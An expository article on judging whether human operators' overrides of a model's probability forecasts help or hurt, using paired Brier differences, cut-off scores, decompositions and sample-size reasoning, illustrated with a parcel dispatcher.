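# Detecting operator bias by scoring human overrides against the system's own forecasts

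## What an override is and what it is compared with

In many organisations, a statistical model makes a forecast and a person makes the final decision. A court's risk tool estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing, and a judge decides whether to release him. Hospital software proposes a drug, and a doctor prescribes it or chooses another. Banks and parole boards work in much the same way, some by choice and some because the law requires human oversight. Green and Chen (2019) call this arrangement "algorithm-in-the-loop" in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

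An override happens when the person sets the model's output aside. Once the outcome is known, anyone with the records can check whether the person or the model came closer, and over many cases, whether the person's overrides help or hurt. People who do worse than the forecasts they replaced may be biased, but they may also be unlucky, erratic or pursuing a goal other than accuracy. This kind of check draws on the grading of forecasts against events, bank supervision, economics and human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines), and no single paper founded it.

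### One delivery, step by step

Suppose a parcel delivery firm uses a model each morning to estimate the probability that each of the day's deliveries will be late. A dispatcher reviews the list and may change any of the probabilities. The firm uses them only to decide which customers to warn of a delay, sending a text message when the probability is 0.50 or above. The driver never sees the probability, and changing it doesn't alter the route or the loading, so the dispatcher's changes can't affect when a parcel arrives. In practice, forecasts are rarely this separate from outcomes.

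Suppose the model gives a parcel a 0.30 probability of arriving late. This is the system forecast, f. For scoring, f must be the number on the screen when the dispatcher decided, even if the model's forecast changed later. The recommendation is the action that follows from comparing f with the cut-off. Here 0.30 is below the cut-off of 0.50, so the system proposes no warning. The dispatcher is the operator, the person with authority to accept or overrule the system in a given case. She knows that the usual driver is off sick and types 0.70. This is the operator forecast, h, which is her own probability for the same event in the same case. Replacing the number makes this an override, whereas leaving it unchanged would have been an acceptance. The parcel arrives late that evening, so the resolved outcome, y, is 1 (it would be 0 for a parcel on time).

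On this parcel the dispatcher did better, since her 0.70 was closer to the outcome, 1, than the model's 0.30. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. One parcel proves very little, though, because 0.30 is a good forecast if three in ten such parcels are late. Each override is always compared with the forecast it replaced, so how often a dispatcher is right doesn't by itself show whether she improved on the model.

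### Changing a number and reversing an action

Going from 0.30 to 0.70 crossed the cut-off, so this override changed both the probability and the action. Had the dispatcher typed 0.45, only the probability would have changed, and the customer would still have received no text. A change from 0.48 to 0.52 reverses the action even though the two forecasts barely differ.

Many systems log only the action. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a record for clinical software that holds the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken and the patient's later outcome. This record is detailed by the field's standards, but it has no place for the clinician's own probability. A rejection alone doesn't show whether the clinician put the chance of the event at 0.51 or 0.95, or whether she agreed with the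 system's probability but wanted a different cut-off.

Some evidence also suggests that a recommendation affects people beyond the prediction behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases. If that carries over to other settings, two firms with the same model could see quite different numbers of overrides because one screen shows "0.48" and the other shows "no warning". Where operators state a probability, it is better to score that than the override.

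### The four cases

For actions, the possibilities fit in a small table. A recommendation counts as right if it was to send a warning for a parcel that turned out to be late, or to send none for a parcel that arrived on time. "Overrides" here means that the dispatcher reverses the recommendation.

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher accepts | The customer gets correct information. The only cost is the time spent on review. | The system's error goes through. A customer waits in without warning, or rearranges her day for a parcel that comes on time. |
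| Dispatcher overrides | The customer suffers the same kind of error, and this time the dispatcher introduced it. | The dispatcher catches the error. This is the benefit that pays for having a dispatcher. |

An override score covers only the bottom row, so a dispatcher who accepts everything has no overrides to score, even though they may be accepting all of the model's mistakes.

The two harmful cells correspond to opposite failures. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's forecasts in favor of a less accurate alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which starts from the observation that forecasters often choose a human over a statistical model that forecasts better. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the operator could have known. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classed it as "misuse" of automation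 and linked it to failures of monitoring. A single bad override or acceptance is not enough for either label.

The same people can both reject good advice and accept bad advice. In one experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers and adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they turned down a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer in only 28.9% of cases. But when the action is yes-or-no, such as whether to send a text, reversing a wrong recommendation is always right, and the table relies on that.

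The table leaves out what the operator would have done without the system. If the dispatcher was going to send no warning anyway, her acceptance of "no warning" shows that she agrees with the model, but not how much she relies on it. To address this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people decide, see the advice, and then decide again. Their measures count only cases where the first decision and the advice conflict. Participants also decided before seeing the advice in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, but workplaces rarely require this.

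Where a first answer does exist, the costs add up in a simple way. Let p be the person's accuracy alone and a the machine's. Let w be the rate at which the person gives up a right answer for wrong advice, and g the rate at which the person swaps a wrong answer for right advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives the accuracy of the advised person, in different letters, as

accuracy = p·a + p·(1 − a)·(1 − w) + (1 − p)·a·g

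The formula's terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the person is right and holds firm, and where only the machine is right and the person gives way. The formula treats the person's mistakes and the machine's as independent, which they often won't be. With p = 0.70, a = 0.80, w = 0.30 and g = 0.60, the result is 0.802, slightly better than the machine alone. Raising w to 0.40 lowers it to 0.788, and the firm would then do better without the person.

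Not every disagreement does harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills (2024)* has a separate row for advice that is about as good as the person's own answer, where following or ignoring it makes little difference. A change from 0.30 to 0.33 on the dispatcher's screen belongs in that row.

### Clinical versus statistical prediction

Psychologists have argued over a version of this comparison since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared "clinical" judgement, in which a person weighs the evidence in their head, with a formula or table applied to the same person's data. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the formula did as well or better in all of the roughly 20 studies available at the time.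 Grove and Meehl's own count had grown to 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician, even though the clinicians had extra information in most of them. A separate 2006 meta-analysis, summarised in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), covered 48 predictions and found that statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10% and the two were level in 38%.

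Those studies mostly compared a clinician with a formula across a whole run of cases, whereas an operator picks the cases she overrides, so the record doesn't settle whether overrides help. Meehl's example shows why the difference matters. A table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows about the leg should drop the figure to near zero. A dispatcher who overrode only when she had information this decisive would beat the model on her overrides, even if she would be less accurate than the model across all cases. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things. He added that once the clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially", that is, by keeping count.

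Recht objects that scoring by counting outcomes favors statistical rules, because if the grade is an average and the future resembles the past, the best method is a statistical rule more or less by definition. That seems right where both sides have the same data, which is the condition Meehl set. The objection has much less force when the operator can see the broken leg and the model cannot.

### What counts as operator bias

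Operator bias is error in an operator's overrides that runs consistently in one direction or against one kind of case. For probabilities, an operator is biased if the average of h − y, taken over all her overrides or over those of one kind, would approach a value other than zero as cases accumulated. The breakdown by kind is necessary because a dispatcher may overstate lateness in one district and understate it in another, so that the errors average out to zero.

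Error has to be measured against the actual outcome. A dispatcher who raises nearly every forecast she overrides is not biased if the model tends to forecast too low and she is correcting for that.

Doing worse than the model on average is different from being biased. Suppose that 30 in every 100 parcels on a route arrive late, with nothing to tell them apart beforehand, and that the model gives each parcel a 0.30 probability of being late. Ana overrides every forecast to 0.50. Ben enters 0.50 for half of the parcels and 0.10 for the other half, in no particular pattern. Both do worse than the model by an average of 0.04 in squared error per parcel. Ana's errors average +0.20, so she is biased. Ben's average zero, so his errors are noise rather than bias. A biased operator can also be more accurate than the model. If roadworks make 80% of parcels late on a route where the model still forecasts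 0.30, a dispatcher who always enters 0.95 overstates the risk every day but is much closer to the true rate than the model is.

Operator bias is discrimination when the kind of case it applies to is a kind of person. Someone who overstates delays on rainy days is biased but does not discriminate against anyone. Green and Chen asked online workers to predict defendants' and borrowers' behaviour with the help of a risk score. Almost every way of presenting the score made predictions more accurate, but the workers responded to it with racial bias in every case, so better accuracy does not prove fairness. These workers were laypeople, and judges or loan officers may behave differently. In real sentencing, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026), Stevenson and Doleac found that race, age, marital status and employment all predicted where judges departed from algorithmic advice. Such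 a pattern is a reason to examine outcomes, but it does not by itself establish that the departures were errors.

### The inference and its premises

The reasoning that people most often want to apply to an override record is this:

> These overrides scored worse than the forecasts they replaced, so this operator is biased.

It needs all of the following to be true.

1. Both forecasts cover the same cases at the same moment. Grove and Meehl threw out studies in which clinicians could "reserve judgment" while the formula had to predict for everyone, because the clinicians might simply have skipped the hard cases. Timing matters for the same reason. A dispatcher's guess at nine o'clock should not face a model forecast that includes the ten o'clock traffic.

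2. There are enough cases. A dispatcher who overrides ten times in a month can have a bad month through luck alone.

3. The outcomes are visible, and the decision did not alter them. Bail breaks this premise badly. As Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, point out, a court observes pretrial misconduct only among defendants whom the judge released, so there is no outcome for a defendant whom the algorithm would have released and the judge detained. The delivery firm would have a different problem if a high number sent out a second van: the parcel would then arrive on time because the dispatcher had marked it as late.

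4. Operator and system have the same aim. A dispatcher who believes 0.40 may type 0.60 because unwarned customers make angry calls, and her number is then no longer a forecast. Angelova and colleagues face the same difficulty with judges who simply prefer to release more or fewer people, and they handle it by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. Singh and colleagues list five sources of clinicians' overrides: private information, real clinical disagreement, lack of time or staff, an institutional protocol, and lack of the skill to carry the recommendation out. A clinician who is short of time or bound by a protocol may agree with the system entirely. Since clinicians don't label their overrides this way, an analyst has to infer the reason, and the scheme itself still awaits validation.

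5. The errors have a direction. Ana and Ben have the same score against the model, and the inference is true of Ana and false of Ben.

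## The paired Brier score on overridden cases

To compare a dispatcher with the model she overruled, the firm needs to measure how far each forecast was from the outcome. A forecast's Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability that the parcel arrives late and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it arrives on time. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of these, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the parcel arrives late and 0.49 if it arrives on time. A forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way.

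Some publications add the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score. Merkle and Hartman (2018) do this in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, so a reader has to halve their scores before comparing them with the ones here.

### Why an honest forecast scores best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a dispatcher believes that a parcel has a chance q of being late, and she types x. By her own lights, her expected Brier score is

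q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the term q(1 − q), which comes from the parcel's unpredictability. The other term is zero when x = q and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected score by typing what she believes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, and a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.40. Counting right and wrong calls would rate the two forecasts equally, since both are above 0.5.

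The absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't a proper score. If an event has a probability of 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected difference of 0.48, while a forecast of 1 has an expected difference of only 0.40. A firm that graded its dispatchers this way would encourage them to give forecasts more extreme than their actual beliefs.

Because the Brier score is proper, forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. They may still have other reasons to misreport, such as wanting to avoid angry phone calls, and their honest beliefs can be wrong.

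### The difference on one case

The paired Brier difference, D, is the operator's squared error minus the system's on the same case:

D = (h − y)² − (f − y)²

A positive D means that the operator did worse. Multiplying out the squares, the y² terms cancel, which leaves

D = h² − f² − 2y(h − f) = (h − f)(h + f − 2y)

Now take many overrides with the same f and the same h, and let q be the share of them in which the event happened. The average is

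mean D = (h − f)(h + f − 2q)

This is zero when q = (h + f)/2, the point halfway between the two forecasts. The operator scores better than the model on average only if the true frequency is closer to her forecast than to the model's, which means above the midpoint if she raised the forecast and below it if she lowered it.

### Ten overrides

Suppose a dispatcher raises the forecast probability of late arrival for ten parcels from 0.20 to 0.60. Each late parcel gives D = 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48, and each on-time parcel gives D = 0.36 − 0.04 = +0.32. The break-even frequency is therefore 40%, or four late parcels out of ten.

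| Late parcels out of ten | Dispatcher's Brier score | Model's Brier score | Mean D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.220 | +0.080 |
| 4 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.260 | 0.340 | −0.080 |

When three parcels (30%) were late, the dispatcher was right that the model's 20% forecast was too low. Her own forecast still scored worse because she raised it too far. Any forecast between 20% and 40% would have scored better than the model's. So a manager who hears "I knew those parcels were riskier than the computer thought" should ask how much riskier she said they were.

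Only two parcels separate a clear loss from a clear win here.

In a real log, f and h differ from parcel to parcel, so no single break-even frequency applies, and the analyst calculates D for each override and averages the results. Large changes dominate that average. Moving a forecast from 0.30 to 0.33 gains 0.041 if the parcel is late and loses 0.019 if it isn't, so a single override from 0.20 to 0.60 on a punctual parcel cancels the gains from seven of these small overrides on late parcels. This seems right to me as a measure of accuracy, but a dispatcher's mean D can depend on a few large overrides.

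### The same parcels

Suppose the model's average score over all of the day's parcels is 0.150. In the case with five late parcels, the dispatcher's score of 0.260 is worse than that average, but the ten parcels she changed were hard to forecast, and the model scored 0.340 on them.

Question difficulty can easily affect a score more than the choice of forecaster does. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, scored language models on prediction-market questions and compared them by the same paired difference. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics (only 34 questions) and 0.205 on sports. Replacing it with Claude Opus 4.6 changed the overall score by just 0.009.

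Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. In that comparison, the 95% intervals for the two models' separate scores overlapped (0.173 to 0.193 and 0.181 to 0.203), but the interval for the paired difference excluded zero. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) explains that most of the variation in a Brier score comes from the questions, so two forecasters' intervals can look alike even if one beats the other on every question. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) takes differences question by question for the same reason. These papers mostly compare software with software, but the arithmetic is the same when one of the forecasters is a person.

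Two dispatchers are harder to compare with each other, because each chooses which parcels to override. Merkle and Hartman warn that their methods for breaking down Brier scores can't directly handle forecasters who answer different questions or decide when to answer. If Ana's mean D is −0.03 and Ben's is −0.01, Ana improved more on the model per override, but the model may have been easier to beat on her route.

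### The same moment

Both forecasts also have to date from the moment of the override, because forecasting gets easier as the event approaches. Yang and colleagues collected forecasts at various times before events resolved and found that Brier scores generally improved towards the end. Several language models scored better than the market price well before the event but worse close to it. If a firm overwrites its model's old forecasts with new ones, it gives the model the advantage of forecasting later than the operator.

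The forecast on the screen may already be old when the operator overrides it, so freezing f at that number still leaves some difference in timing. Suppose the model runs at six in the morning, and at nine the dispatcher hears that a bridge has closed. The right f is still the six o'clock forecast, because that is what she replaced. But if running the model again at nine would have picked up the closure, the firm needs fresher forecasts more than it needs her judgement.

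Thunderstorm forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology have such a gap. Meteorologists there edit an automated map of probabilities by hand. According to Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, the automated map is ready about 20 hours before the first forecast day begins, and the edited map goes out about 8 hours before. The meteorologists may therefore have about 12 hours of extra information, which could explain part of any improvement in the score.

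### Overrides that record only yes or no

Many logs record the model's probability but only the operator's action. Coding "the dispatcher says late" as h = 1 assigns her a certainty she never claimed, which can reverse the sign of D. In the case with five late parcels, her actual forecasts of 0.60 gave D = −0.08, so she beat the model. Coding them as h = 1 gives her a score of 0.500 against the model's 0.340, so D = +0.16 and she appears to have lost to it.

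With h = 1 and f = 0.20, the break-even frequency is 60%. But a dispatcher who sends a text is claiming that a warning is worth sending, not that the parcel is more than 60% likely to be late.

Rounding the model's forecast as well, so that 0.20 becomes 0, treats the two sides more equally. Both then make five errors in ten, and D is zero. But this counts a needless text and a missed warning as equally bad, so it assumes a cut-off of 0.50 whether or not the firm uses that value.

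The better remedy is to ask the dispatcher for a probability at the time of the override. One extra box on the screen is enough, but she has to fill it in before the outcome is known, because once she learns that a parcel was late, she is unlikely to remember accurately what she believed that morning.

Old logs can't be repaired this way. For those, the analyst can score the action at the decision's own cut-off.

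### Scoring the action at its cut-off

Suppose the firm lowers its cut-off to 0.30 because customers mind an unannounced delay more than a needless text. If it chose 0.30 sensibly, the cut-off shows how it weighs the two errors. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains that a cut-off of c suits a decision-maker who weights false alarms and missed events in the ratio c to 1 − c. The paper's cut-off score gives a penalty of 2c for a false alarm, 2(1 − c) for a miss and 0 for a correct action.

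At a cut-off of 0.30, the penalty is 0.6 for a needless text and 1.4 for a missed warning. The model's forecast of 0.20 is below the cut-off, so it leads to no texts, while the dispatcher's overrides lead to a text for each of the ten parcels.

- With five late parcels, the dispatcher sends five needless texts, for an average cost of 0.30 per parcel. The model would have missed five delays, for an average of 0.70. The difference is −0.40 in her favour.
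- With three late parcels, she sends seven needless texts and the model would have missed three delays. Both average 0.42, so the difference is zero.

For overrides that turn "no warning" into "warning", the average difference is always 2(c − q), and the break-even frequency is the cut-off. The sign flips for overrides in the other direction. This calculation doesn't use h, so it works on a log that contains only actions.

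The cut-off has to reflect real costs, though. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that linking thresholds to costs assumes people set their thresholds optimally. If the firm picked 0.30 because it was the software's default, the score depends on an arbitrary cut-off.

### How the Brier score combines the cut-offs

With three late parcels, the dispatcher lost by 0.080 on the Brier score and tied at the cut-off of 0.30. Both results are correct. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score is a weighted mixture of cut-off scores. The Brier score weights all cut-offs between 0 and 1 equally.

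For the ten parcels, both forecasts lead to the same action at cut-offs below 0.20 or above 0.60, so the difference is zero there. Between 0.20 and 0.60, the difference is 2(c − 0.30), so the overrides help anyone with a cut-off between 0.20 and 0.30 and hurt anyone with a cut-off between 0.30 and 0.60. The difference adds up to −0.01 over the first of these ranges and +0.09 over the second, for a total of +0.08, which is the paired Brier difference.

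The Brier score therefore suits forecasts that many people use for different purposes, or a firm that may change its cut-off. For a firm with one settled cut-off, much of the Brier score concerns decisions the firm will never face. The cut-off score is cruder in that it treats forecasts of 0.35 and 0.95 alike when the cut-off is 0.30. An analyst can compute both scores if the log records probabilities.

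An average score can hide where overrides make forecasts worse, as it did for the Australian meteorologists' edits. Over the tropical waters north of the country in the summer of 2022–23, the edited forecasts had a better Brier score than the automated ones, although they did about as well as the best constant forecast for the region. Loveday and colleagues then scored the day-ahead forecasts separately at each cut-off, the probability at which a user would act. The edits made the forecasts worse for cut-offs between 22% and 29%, and equal or better everywhere else. Meteorologists had regularly capped their probabilities just below 30% because a separate outlook for emergency services used 30% as the boundary between "possible" and "likely". An event organiser who cancels at 25% would therefore have been better off with the automated forecast, even though the edited one was better for an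 organiser who cancels at 40%.

### From the overrides to the whole record

When the dispatcher accepts a forecast, the firm uses f, so the acceptance changes nothing and contributes a difference of zero. Her effect on the whole record is therefore

change in Brier score = override rate × mean D

If she reviews 200 parcels and overrides ten, her override rate is 5%. A mean D of +0.08 then raises the score of the forecasts the firm uses by 0.004, say from 0.150 to 0.154. A colleague who overrides 40% of parcels with a mean D of −0.02 lowers the score by 0.008, which is twice the size of her effect even though his average effect per override is smaller.

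Whether a dispatcher is judged on her total or mean D also affects her incentive to be honest. For the best total, she should correct every forecast she disagrees with, because each honest correction lowers her expected total. Mean D per override can instead reward her for withholding small corrections. If she believes 0.30 where the model says 0.20, her expected D is only −0.01, so correcting the forecast would worsen an average of −0.08 by moving it toward zero. The Brier score is still proper for each forecast she makes, but she can improve her average by choosing which forecasts to correct.

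The log has no separate forecast from the dispatcher for an accepted parcel, so the parcel's zero doesn't mean that accepting it was wise. A good mean D on ten overrides also doesn't imply that she would beat the model on the other 190 parcels. To find out, the firm would have to ask for her forecasts on a random sample of parcels before she sees the model's.

### Splitting the difference into parts

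Mean D shows how much the operator gained or lost without showing how. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, split a paired Brier difference into three parts that add up to it exactly. In the notation used here, with a bar for an average,

mean D = [(h̄ − ȳ)² − (f̄ − ȳ)²] + [var(h) − var(f)] − 2 cov(y, h − f)

The first bracket compares how far each side's average forecast lies from the actual event rate (mean bias). The second compares how widely each side's forecasts vary (dispersion). The covariance term measures alignment, or whether the operator raised the forecasts for cases in which the event happened. This term is negative when alignment is good.

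The split distinguishes Ana, who always entered 0.50, from Ben, who entered 0.50 or 0.10 in no particular pattern. Carla worked a different route with the same overall rate of delay. She entered the same numbers as Ben, but half of the parcels she marked 0.50 were late, as were a tenth of those she marked 0.10.

| | Mean bias | Dispersion | Alignment | Mean D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.04 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |
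| Ben | 0 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Carla | 0 | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

Ben and Carla vary their forecasts equally and differ only in alignment. Carla also matches an ideal case that Nakatani and Hashimoto derive, in which a forecaster adds real information and uses it perfectly, and the gain in alignment is twice the increase in dispersion. For this reason, neither alignment nor dispersion is very informative without the other.

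The parts of a difference in Brier score can be much larger than the difference itself. Nakatani and Hashimoto fitted three models to hospital records of patients with diabetes and tested them on 23,325 held-out patients. A penalised regression (LASSO) beat a random forest by only 0.00025, because two larger parts mostly cancelled. The regression's forecasts varied less, which gave a dispersion part of −0.00073, but they also tracked the outcomes less closely, which gave an alignment part of +0.00051.

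Nakatani and Hashimoto acknowledge that their algebra follows from a decomposition Frank Yates published in 1982. They add an interpretation in terms of each patient's true, unobserved risk, and a proof that the comparison doesn't require estimating that risk. Their confidence intervals assume two fixed prediction rules, but a dispatcher learns, gets tired and chooses her cases. The split still holds arithmetically for her record, but the intervals may not be valid. The mean-bias part also doesn't show the direction of the bias. If the model's forecasts average 0.20, the dispatcher's average 0.40 and 30% of parcels are late, it equals zero, although the model is ten points too low and the dispatcher ten points too high.

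### Rare events

The Brier score is least useful when the event is rare, because squared gaps between small probabilities are tiny. Suppose the model gives certain parcels a 0.001 chance of being lost, a dispatcher raises this to 0.01, and one in a hundred of them is lost. She has corrected a tenfold error, but her mean D is only −0.000081. Over 10,000 such overrides, her total gain is 0.81. She would lose all of it by raising the chance of lateness from 0.20 to 0.60 for just three parcels that then arrived on time.

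Understating a risk also raises the Brier score less than overstating it by the same factor. Loveday and colleagues ran a simulation in which the event happened one time in eight. Forecasts equal to the true probabilities scored 0.100, forecasts of half the true probability scored 0.106, and forecasts of double scored 0.125. Doubling moves a forecast twice as far from the true probability as halving does, and because the Brier score squares the error, doubling adds four times as much to the score.

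Nakatani and Hashimoto's hospital data show how close together Brier scores can be when the outcome is rare. About 9% of the patients returned to hospital within 30 days, so giving everyone a 9% chance would score about 0.082. All three models scored about 0.080. The gap is small partly because the models were weak at ranking patients by risk, but an analyst who saw only the scores could easily conclude that the models were no better than a constant forecast.

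The usual alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that the logarithmic score weights each cut-off c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a cut-off of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.50. The choice of score matters little in the middle of the scale. When an operator changes a forecast from 0.20 to 0.60, the break-even frequency is 40% under the Brier score and 38.7% under the logarithmic score.

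The logarithmic score can penalize extreme forecasts too heavily. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite score, and the average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that a set of solar-flare forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency had an infinite logarithmic score but a better Brier score than a rival whose logarithmic score was finite. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". The logarithmic score is a risky choice for an override log because dispatchers in a hurry will type 0 and 1.

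For a rare event tied to a clear action, the cut-off score avoids both problems. If the firm insures any parcel with at least a 0.005 chance of being lost, the dispatcher's overrides from 0.001 to 0.01 cross that threshold, and the average difference is 2(0.005 − 0.01) = −0.01 per parcel. That is more than a hundred times her paired Brier difference in size, and a forecast of 0 or 1 can't make it infinite.

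## How many overrides a verdict needs

The dispatcher who raised the forecasts for ten parcels from 0.20 to 0.60 scored worse than the model when three were late and better when five were. Before the firm draws conclusions from a mean D like hers, it needs to know how much that mean would vary by chance alone.

### The spread of D

For a fixed f and h, D can take only two values, one for each outcome, and they lie 2|h − f| apart. If the event's true frequency is q, the standard deviation of D is

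SD = 2|h − f|√(q(1 − q))

With q = 0.30, the dispatcher's overrides have a standard deviation of 0.8 × √0.21, or about 0.37. The mean of n independent overrides has a standard error of SD/√n.

If 30% of such parcels are late in the long run, her true mean D is +0.08. The standard error falls to half of that after (2 × 0.37/0.08)² overrides, or about 84. A test on 84 overrides would still be unreliable, because her observed mean is about as likely to fall below 0.08 as above it and would therefore miss the two-standard-error mark about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) with the usual two-sided 5% test, the firm needs about 165 overrides.

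The firm doesn't know q in advance. The spread is largest at q = 0.50, where it equals |h − f|, so a cautious analyst would plan for 100 overrides instead of 84.

### What ten overrides can establish

With ten overrides, the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of each result. The dispatcher appears worse than the model if three or fewer parcels are late, equal to it if four are, and better if five or more are.

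| True share late | True mean D | Appears worse | Appears level | Appears better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (model exactly right) | +0.16 | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| 30% | +0.08 | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| 40% (break-even) | 0 | 38% | 25% | 37% |
| 60% (dispatcher exactly right) | −0.16 | 5% | 11% | 83% |

Three late parcels out of ten are weak evidence, because a dispatcher who is exactly as good as the model would appear worse in 38% of such records.

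Ten overrides can expose a gross failure. If none of the ten parcels is late, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a break-even dispatcher would have only a 0.6% chance of a record that bad. But even if each parcel has exactly the 20% chance of being late that the model forecast, there is only an 11% chance that all ten arrive on time, so the firm would usually miss the failure.

### Large and small corrections

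Dividing the true mean D by its standard deviation cancels the size of the change. With m for the midpoint between f and h, the number of overrides needed to reach two standard errors is

n = 4q(1 − q)/(m − q)²

The number of overrides needed depends on how far the true frequency lies from the break-even frequency, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts. Small corrections are hard to judge because the midpoint lies close to both forecasts. If a dispatcher raises a forecast from 0.20 to 0.60 and is exactly right, 24 overrides are enough, but it takes about 3,900 if she raises it from 0.30 to 0.33 and is exactly right.

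Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the same variance for a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. They assume that a forecaster typically departs from the price by 0.15 and that events happen half the time. Under these assumptions, detecting an average gain of 0.05 with 80% power takes 56 predictions, a gain of 0.02 takes 348, and a gain of 0.01 takes 1,392. Their formula gives about 130 overrides for the delivery example, fewer than 165 because their test is one-sided. It checks for a difference in only one direction, so it needs less data.

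A forecaster who departs from the price by 0.15 and is exactly right gains only 0.0225 on average, so several hundred predictions is close to the fewest that could distinguish that forecaster from the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated 350 predictions each for several artificial forecasters, three of which had access to the true probabilities. The best of those three gained 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036, and the test couldn't reliably distinguish any of the three from the market. The benchmark has no reported live results yet.

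Bold forecasts increase the standard error under the paper's own formula, although the paper wrongly suggests that they reduce it. They help only when the forecaster is right, because the expected gain then grows faster than the standard error.

### What pairing does to the noise

Pairing usually reduces the noise, but how much depends on the two forecasts. If the dispatcher had raised the forecast for each parcel from 0.20 to 0.30, a late parcel would worsen both scores, and most of that change would cancel in D. An analyst who treated the two average scores as coming from separate parcels would need 13 times as many overrides to detect the same difference.

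Her actual change, from 0.20 to 0.60, crosses 0.50, so the effect reverses. A late parcel hurts the model's score and improves hers, so the two errors add up in D. Treating the scores as separate would understate the noise and put the number of overrides needed at 53 instead of 84. Pairing is still correct here because it gives the true spread.

### Overrides that share a cause

These sample sizes assume that overrides are independent. If a dispatcher raises forty forecasts because a storm is coming, she has made one judgement about the weather, and the forty parcels will mostly be late or on time together. Overrides for a customer who is never at home can be correlated in the same way.

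If each cause covers k overrides, and the values of D within a cause have correlation ρ, then n overrides carry about as much information as n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 84 overrides, seven a day for 12 days, and a correlation of 0.3, the firm has the equivalent of 30 independent overrides.

Estimating ρ is awkward, but a bootstrap over clusters avoids it. The analyst groups the overrides by cause, such as by day, and draws 12 days at random from the 12, allowing repeats. She keeps every override from each drawn day and computes the mean D. She repeats this a few thousand times and uses the range of the middle 95% of those means as the confidence interval.

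Żatuchin (2026) used this method in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* to compare forecasts of which brands a chatbot would name. Each round of testing scored 648 forecasts, but these came from repeats and translations of only nine families of questions, so Żatuchin resampled the nine families. In the first round, one forecasting rule beat another by 0.053 in Brier score, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.086. Żatuchin cautions that the interval is approximate because there are so few clusters. A firm's interval would be approximate for the same reason if its thousands of overrides came from only nine storms.

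The standard test in economics handles dependence over time. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published it in 1995, and *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) describes it as a carefully adapted Student's t-test. The statistic is

DM = mean D / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)/n)

Here γ₀ is the variance of D, and γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the covariances between values of D one step apart, two steps apart and further. If the covariances were all zero, this would be an ordinary t-test on the differences. A test statistic beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

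The earthquake study used daily scores in the test, and the delivery firm could do the same with each day's total D. A one-day storm then counts as one observation, and the covariances between days account for longer storms. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3 and more distant days have none, the standard error is 26% higher than it would be if the days were independent.

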